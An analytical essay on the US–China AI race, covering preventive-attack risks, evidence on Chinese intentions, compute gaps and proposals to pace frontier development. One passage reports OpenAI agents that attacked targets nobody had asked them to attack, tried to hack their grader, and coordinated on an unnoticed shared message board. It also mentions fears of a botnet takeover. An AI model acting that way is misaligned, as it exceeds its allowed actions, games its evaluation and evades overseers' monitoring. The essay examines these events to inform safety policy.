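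Mazarr adds that the threat is hardly believable, because neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less would be enough. Data centres are expensive, few at the frontier, and too hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that these lesser measures could delay a rival's programme, but Mazarr is probably right that destroying it would take far more force. A cyberattack might ruin one training run, but the researchers, the algorithms and any copies of the model would survive.

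Timing is another problem, because intelligence agencies would have to decide when a rival's project had become intolerable, and there is no obvious moment. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with growing paranoia. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that once AI began to improve itself, the process might take days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees that a takeoff of that length would probably give China time to notice and act. But this complicates both sides' arguments, because a slow transition gives a rival time to sabotage the leader and also time to catch up, which would reduce its need for sabotage.

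Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about their scheme are really complaints about a race to superintelligence. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack whether or not anyone had published a doctrine. They expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's work. This argument is a fair reply to people who would race without planning for the rival's reaction. It is less persuasive against Mazarr, who wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. If officials come to see sabotage as normal self-defence, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, they may also use it earlier and on weaker evidence.

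The two camps give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting them in ways that others could take for a drastic escalation, because deterrence requires each side to stay vulnerable. Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and harden them so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. A rival would have little reason to start a war over data centres it could not destroy. But building such data centres takes years, and a rival that expects to lose its chance to strike has a reason to strike sooner, just as Israel preferred to bomb the Osirak reactor before it was running. Hardening is therefore safest if it begins long before anyone thinks AGI is close.

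### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND by Burdette and Demelash, is the most systematic analysis of this question. It examines four factors in a state's decision to attack: how the balance of power is about to shift, how well each method of attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The shift in power corresponds to p1 − p2 in the model, and the cost of attacking corresponds to c. The model leaves out how well an attack would work because it assumes that war settles the matter for good. Whether leaders think conflict is inevitable affects how much a country expects to lose by staying at peace.

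The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios. It finds that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI doesn't have to guess how much it matters. It may also be able to use AGI to make its attack more effective and to protect itself against retaliation.

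Burdette and Demelash's result is a problem for the argument that democracies must get to AGI first. It suggests that as China caught up, America would be tempted to use force to keep its lead, as Groves was in 1946 to keep the atomic monopoly. Anyone who counts on a permanent lead has to either plan for that attack or explain why it would be unnecessary.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than almost anything else in this analysis. According to the passages Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. Slow adoption makes war less likely because a country that is behind thinks it has time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that explaining to politicians how powerful AGI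 could be might make war more likely. Speeches in favour of racing might do the same, since foreign governments hear them too. Katzke and Futerman make this point about Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", which gives Beijing and Moscow a clear reason to fear for their survival.

Patell and Guest list three claims that a rival may doubt: that AI can deliver a decisive advantage at all, that America is about to get it, and that America would use it to destroy the rival's independence. The two-period model shows how much these doubts reduce the rival's incentive to attack. As before, p1 is 0.8 and c is 0.1, but p2 now falls to 0.2 only if all three claims are true and otherwise stays at 0.8. The rival, which is the declining country in the model, then fights only if it thinks the probability that all three are true is above about 56 per cent. If the claims were independent, it would have to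 be more than 82 per cent sure of each. At 70 per cent for each, the combined probability is about 34 per cent, and the rival waits.

So America would only need to keep the combined fear below the level at which war looks worthwhile, rather than persuade China that America is harmless. Patell and Guest find that ordinary promises are a weak way to do this. A public pledge works because breaking it damages a country's reputation, but a country with overwhelming power may no longer care about its reputation. An aggressive government could also make the pledge and break it once it had the advantage. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election. Patell and Guest think it is hard to make restraint credible if everyone is certain that America will get a decisive advantage, but much more feasible under the uncertainty that actually exists.

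Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to think a preventive attack is unlikely. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attacker could not be sure of eliminating the rival's programme. But this disbelief may not last, and while it makes war less likely, it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop a far smaller change in the balance of power than advocates of racing predict.

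They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing claims as its territory. An AI race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war. War over Taiwan seems more likely than a sudden raid on an American data centre, and it would be closer to what happened in 1914. German leaders had feared Russia's growth for years without attacking, and they acted on that fear only during a crisis that had begun for other reasons.

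A non-nuclear attack might be easier to start than to contain. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might hope to keep a cyberattack or conventional strike limited, which makes an attack more likely. In the model, the attacker acts on the cost it expects. If it expects c to be 0.1 and the true cost is 0.5, it starts a war it would have avoided had it known.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

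The commitment problem applies to AI almost unchanged. In 1948 America could not have bound itself to treat the Soviet Union gently for ever, and today neither America nor China can guarantee how it would behave with superintelligence. Force also has similar limits, since bombing a data centre would not remove an algorithm, just as bombing a reactor did not remove Iraqi scientists' knowledge. Nuclear weapons make any large attack on a great power extremely dangerous, an objection Eisenhower raised in 1954, and this will remain true unless AI can defeat those weapons.

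AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles were. In 1961 better intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had only four missiles ready, which ended fears of a missile gap. Photographs could not settle who leads in AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. One might also have secretly broken into the other's networks, and both might then enter a crisis expecting to win.

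Some military uses of AI would also leave little for a rival to see. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that a country covering the ocean floor with sensors or building huge missile defences would give others time to respond. But if it used AI to analyse intelligence it had already collected, it might suddenly become much better at finding mobile missiles without anyone outside knowing. A rival that didn't notice the advance couldn't attack because of it, though a rival could still attack if it wrongly suspected one.

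Governments built the bomb, but private companies build most advanced AI, which makes it harder to know whom to deter or whose promises to trust. A president can pledge that the armed forces will not use AI to threaten another country, but a company may reach AGI while the government is only partly aware of what the company has. Foreign observers may not believe that the companies are separate from the state anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that when DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players of Go, Chinese military researchers treated its success as a sign of American state power. The Pentagon has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which gives observers some reason to see the companies this way.

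Commercial ownership might also restrain an attacker. Unlike enrichment plants, the data centres that train new models often serve ordinary customers too, so destroying one would harm businesses and perhaps hospitals, including some in neutral countries. On the other hand, a government might expect a milder response to quietly sabotaging a company than to attacking an army base.

The most important difference from the bomb is that a country that loses control of a superintelligence might harm everyone else as much as itself. A Soviet accident with a bomb during the Cold War would mostly have harmed the Soviet Union. A rival could therefore have a reason to attack even if it completely trusted the builder's intentions, and Hendrycks and Khoja think allies would be gravely concerned too.

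The model can include this danger. Suppose an attack would remove the danger altogether, and the country expects p2 to be 0.7, so it would stay at peace if only power mattered. If losing control means only that the country gets nothing in the second period, it fights once it puts the risk above 39 per cent. If it counts human extinction as worse than that, say as −2, it fights once the risk passes 9 per cent. A developer that admits to a risk of that size and carries on gives other countries a motive for war unrelated to who will be stronger.

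The same danger gives the leader a reason to stop that America never had with the bomb, and it gives each side an interest in the other's competence. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They want governments to share alignment research in the same way, and one government can start without an agreement.

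## Whether the rival is racing, and how close it is

Anyone who wants to reach AGI before a rival has to believe that the rival is trying to get there and is not far behind. The scientists who started the American atomic bomb project believed both things about Germany, and in 1939 they had good reasons to. Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies could not confirm this for more than two years.

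### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. In August 1939, Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. They added that a Berlin institute was repeating American uranium experiments, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and the son of a senior German official, was attached to it. Szilárd and Einstein knew that Germany had the physicists, the uranium and a ruler who would use a bomb, but they knew almost nothing about what the German government had decided.

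In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?* gives several reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not rule out that a fission reaction would ignite the atmosphere. German physicists continued with small-scale research. The Americans expanded their project that same year, and at its peak it took 0.4 per cent of national income.

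By early 1944, some British intelligence officers doubted that Germany had a serious programme. The American Alsos mission followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research, and that November it found firm evidence in Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one.

Work on the American bomb continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit because the German threat had gone. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking his colleagues why they were staying. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Rotblat also remembered General Groves saying, in March 1944, that the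 real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the scientists' mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Nobody can test that figure, and it is unfair to call the decision of 1939 a mistake, since even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb was a good reason to start. The scientists failed later, when they learned that they had no rival. By then the project had acquired other purposes, and hardly anyone thought the news was a reason to stop.

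### Signs of a race to AGI

A country can work hard on AI without racing against anyone. Five kinds of evidence would help to show that a government really is racing:

- **Stated aims.** Its leaders name AGI or superintelligence as a goal, and say that they must get there first.
- **Spending.** It pays for far more than companies would buy for commercial reasons.
- **Concentrated computing power.** It gathers scarce chips for one project and takes them away from other users.
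- **Secrecy.** It stops researchers from publishing and restricts their movements.
- **Risks accepted for speed.** It drops tests or safeguards that it would otherwise have kept.

After 1942 the Manhattan Project would have shown all of these signs except the first, because the government kept its aim secret. A lack of public statements is therefore weak evidence that a rival is not racing, and signs that are harder to hide should count for more.

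### The evidence on China

China's plans for AI are ambitious, but they say little about AGI. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Its main current strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even that may not refer to AGI, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Officials at the main economic planning body have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit countries through wide use rather than through being invented there first.

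President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the leader to share. In November, the Party journal *Qiushi* published a warning about an intelligence explosion, which is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, though some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

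The same documents also allow a more worrying reading. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that the Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. He thinks both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will win economically and militarily in the coming decades. A government that believed this might race to build the most powerful AI even if it never mentioned AGI.

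Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Zhipu plans a "fully self-training" model, and jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". These companies give jacquesthibs the impression that they now take AGI seriously but have not yet absorbed the idea of something far beyond it. If so, they may want to build AGI first without believing that whoever does so will dominate the world.

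Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment. The bank intended the money for the whole AI industry over five years, or roughly $28 billion a year, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

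There is even less sign of concentrated computing power. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's chips, as a state-led AGI project would need to do. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The government could later order companies to pool their chips, but a project on that scale would be hard to hide.

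The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Chinese authorities have told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. Yet Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of leading models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run the models. A government guarding a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow this. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

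Publishing weights is also a risk, because a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports with some pride that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 ranked first in the world on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Zhipu published the model's weights, which gave that ability to everyone, including criminals. But publishing weights also helps rivals, so it looks more like a bid for customers than for AGI. Dario Amodei, quoted by Bauschard, says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He may be right, but this is a prediction, and he offers no example.

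In *The most dangerous fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, concluded from the earlier part of this evidence that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A similar passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues describes the real race to AGI as one among mostly American companies. His conclusion still describes the Chinese government well. It describes Chinese companies less well than it did in early 2025, and if they begin to automate their own research, the government's intentions may matter less than they do now.

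### How large the gap is

A rival that isn't racing could still arrive first if it were close enough. The main measures of the gap give very different impressions.

| Measure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best public models | China about six months behind |
| Total AI computing power | United States ahead by about nine to one |
| Large data centres | Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 |
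| Industrial robots | More than half of those installed worldwide in 2024 went to China |
| New generating capacity, next five years | China expected to add almost six times as much |

Most experts give VandeHei the six-month figure, though he warns that there is no very reliable way to measure the gap. The figure also matches the position of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's index in October. Zhou argues that the gap is narrowing, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked an earlier version, Kimi K3, fourth out of 189 models after its release in July. But a rank doesn't show how far ahead the top three are, and American companies have released stronger models since. They also have unreleased models, such as the one that proved a Millennium Prize problem, so comparisons of public models probably understate their lead.

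A country's computing power depends on how many chips it has and how good they are. Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, up to a point. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones need more electricity for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, so inefficient chips are a smaller problem for it than too few chips. Chinese companies must have their chips made in China because American rules have cut them off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's.

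Smuggling may make the gap smaller than it appears. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (ChinaTechNews, December 2026) alleged that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

A nine-to-one advantage in computing power can be consistent with a lead of only six months. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year. A country with a ninth as much would then reach any given level about 19 months after the leader. If better algorithms also make each chip three times as effective every year in both countries, the delay falls to about 11 months. The follower could shorten it further by training on the leader's outputs, or by devoting a larger share of its chips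 to a single model than the leader does. None of this would help the follower overtake the leader, because it would still depend on the leader's discoveries.

The compute gap could matter more later. A company needs chips to run AI researchers as well as to train them, so if two countries had equally good models, the one with nine times the computing power could run about nine times as many copies. A six-month lead might then grow quickly, or it might hardly change if the slowest part of research is something extra copies can't speed up.

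Adoption is a separate contest, and China may be ahead in it. Chinese officials want AI in use across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, and VandeHei reports that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, are Chinese. Bauschard observes that America could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other, for example by allowing a cyberattack that the victim can't detect or recover from.

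Which gap matters depends on how one expects AI to change the world. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant gap is in computing power and unreleased models, where the American lead looks large. If AI instead changes the world as electricity did, factories and power stations matter more, and China is strong in both. But reaching AGI a few months sooner would do little to close a gap in robots, so someone worried about falling behind in adoption has no strong reason to cut safety tests.

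### Who promotes the race story

The political scientist Jack Snyder explained in *Myths of Empire* (1991) how interest groups can lead a great power to exaggerate foreign threats. Groups that gain a lot from a military build-up work hard to promote it, while members of the public, who each lose a little, seldom organise against it. These groups often control the information others would need to check their claims. They also trade support, so each gets its own programme and the country ends up with more than any of them wanted. In time, some come to believe their own propaganda. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance between this pattern and the technology industry's lobbying over China.

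*When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026), the basis for Transformer's article, traced that lobbying. According to a press report the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing Situational Awareness, and it came to manage more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy,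 chips and data centres.

Snyder's account fits some of this evidence better than the rest. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", which is roughly what Snyder would predict. But the groups in his account support each other's demands, whereas the AI companies share a slogan but disagree about one of the most important demands, controls on chip exports. Anthropic wants tighter controls, while Nvidia, which makes money from exports, says that America wins by sharing its technology.

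However, people who stand to gain from a claim may also know the most about it. Engineers at the leading laboratories learn how quickly AI is improving months before anyone else, and their companies can see when someone is copying their models' outputs. Aschenbrenner's fund could equally be evidence that he is sincere, since he bet on his own forecast. People with nothing to gain can also be wrong. Szilárd wasn't selling anything, and he too ended up in a race that Germany had left.

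This reply is persuasive about how close AGI is, but much less so about what China intends. People don't learn what officials in Beijing have decided by working at an American laboratory, and the claim Altman reportedly made in 2017 was about those decisions. During the supposed missile gap, the Air Force knew a great deal about missiles and was still badly wrong about how many the Soviets would build. Specialists on Chinese policy, such as Sheehan, are better placed to judge, and he thinks the American picture of a race is growing less realistic. The critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that the article links to export controls. But the article criticises those groups, so the funding doesn't seem to have determined its conclusions.

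### How the story could come true

Even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that such talk could also encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. In the trust game described earlier, a country should be cautious if it thinks there is at least a 47 per cent chance that its rival will be. A Chinese official who lowered that estimate from 60 per cent to 40 after reading American plans for "global dominance" should therefore switch from caution to racing. American advocates of racing would then have evidence, which they lacked before, that China is racing.

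The story can also weaken people in China who argue for restraint. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China who wanted safety rules.

American talk is not the only influence on Chinese policy, though. China set its goal for 2030 before most of the American alarm, and was trying to build its own chip industry years before the 2022 export controls. Softer language also might not reassure a rival, which may need proof of restraint before it believes in it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and had the weapons destroyed. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and secretly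 built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

American decisions about chips don't match the speeches. In the summer of 2025, the administration published the Action Plan but also decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) examines this contrast. Later that year, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there under certain conditions. Letting Nvidia sell China what it most lacked would have been very odd if officials had believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other.

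Some White House officials did not believe that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction". David Sacks, then the administration's lead official on AI, wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips so that they would have less reason to develop their own. To him, winning meant the world running on American technology. A country can compete for customers in this way for decades without taking any risk with superintelligence.

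By September 2026, Bessent was saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, which could stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they are not allowed to buy. American policy may be starting to match the story of a race. Beijing could see tighter controls as proof that the United States is now racing in earnest, even if Washington meant them as a way to avoid having to race.

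## Time pressure as a reason to slow down

Scott Bessent and Dario Amodei both think that AI has reached a critical period. In September 2026 Bessent concluded that America can't pause, and Amodei concluded that developers must slow down. In his November essay, Amodei calls this period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

People who believe that time is short disagree about whether to slow down because they fear different things most. A month of extra testing is a loss if the greatest danger is that a rival arrives first, but it is worth having if the greatest danger is that developers will build something they can't control, as long as they can use the month to make the system safer. Someone who believes that time is short still has to decide which danger is worse and whether extra time would make the system safer.

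### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest experiments. Amodei thinks this "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with the pause. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't.

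This is a good account of why alignment research is more productive now, but it is too hard on the 2023 proposal. Laboratories didn't need powerful models to protect their systems from theft, and governments didn't need them to write laws or work out how to inspect each other's data centres. Much of that work was still unfinished in 2026, when Anthropic delayed a training run partly to improve its security.

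Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He fears this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Bessent's side can cite this acceleration as a reason to hurry, since a lead may grow by itself once AI does the research.

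The second was an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the models' cybersecurity skills. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months (by September 2027 at the latest), a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

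The incident shows that OpenAI's supervision had fallen badly behind its models. It is weaker evidence that the whole industry has to slow down, because a company could have found a shared message board through better monitoring, without slowing training. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. His case is strongest when he combines the two developments. If better monitoring always takes a year to build, and models improve twice as much in that year as they used to, monitoring will fall further behind even at companies that are trying hard to catch up.

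### The three steps and the extra year or two

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company lets outside experts work inside it with roughly the access of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
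3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He gives no figures, but the launch-timing model can be used to estimate roughly how fast safety research would have to progress. If the risk is 20 per cent and research lowers it by 10 per cent a year, two more years bring it down only to about 16 per cent. Halving it in two years would require a reduction of about 29 per cent a year. Bostrom's case for a brief pause assumes a burst of progress about that fast once researchers have the real system to study. Amodei may be right that they are close to that point, but neither he nor Bostrom has measurements to show it.

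Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Amodei is too hopeful. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI helps with the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that a sufficient slowdown would need an international agreement.

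Even one extra year may be more than the United States can gain alone. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and China continues at full speed, the United States can delay by at most nine months and still reach AGI first, whether it takes the delay in one pause or spreads it over several years.

In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he accepts the main premise of the argument from rivalry, and wants to slow down only as much as the lead allows. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

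### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic had made some temporary changes of pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", rather than companies deciding case by case when to slow down.

The company went further in November, when it delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects. Outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making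 AI more capable. It calls this waiting period an experiment.

In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race, and that no incident prompted the delay. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has paused only pretraining, so it can use much of the time to prepare a better training run.

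The waiting period could matter more if companies kept to it while progress was fastest. Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency lengthen it. Lifland estimated the waiting period's effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

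| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the two middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is still fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one forecasting model of how AI progress will speed up, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of about three for a 60-day wait to provide even the shorter of the two periods Amodei wants.

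Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to 50. After reading the November essay, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate, and he thinks the driver needs to stop (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Security matters as well as days of delay in judging what Anthropic did. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if AGI arrives on the same date. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it has, but the embedded evaluators might be able to, which is a good reason to want them.

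### The employees' letter and a ten-year plan

In July, before Amodei's essays, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI.

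The letter's signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not say when to use it. Even this modest request is hard to reconcile with the claim that the people who understand AI best want to go as fast as possible. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a similar view from OpenAI, that progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it. One of the letter's signatories added that pacing would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

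The same month, the AI Futures Project published a much fuller plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main methods as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The two governments make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and researchers spend a decade working cautiously on alignment.

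Life in the scenario would still feel fast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". Such rapid growth weakens the objection that slowing down means giving up the benefits of AI, since most of them would come from systems well short of superintelligence. This is less comforting for people who are old or ill now and hope superintelligence will cure them.

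Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous kinds of research, but people could keep using the safe AI they already have. The agreement would last until developers could go further without catastrophic risk, however long that took.

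Plan A would gain years, compared with months for Amodei's waiting period, but it depends on China's cooperation. Lifland wants America to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. But the pause would create its own deadline. If America had a nine-month lead and China didn't slow down, a complete stop would use up the lead in nine months. Chinese negotiators would know this and could gain by stalling. America would therefore need to see early signs of Chinese restraint and decide in advance how long to wait for them.

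### Objections in Washington

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within days. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) reports his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and his claim that China would gain most from a slowdown. Leavy (2026) argues this objection in more detail in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He thinks a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that the proposal threatens both routes. He says China already leads in open-weight models, and that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

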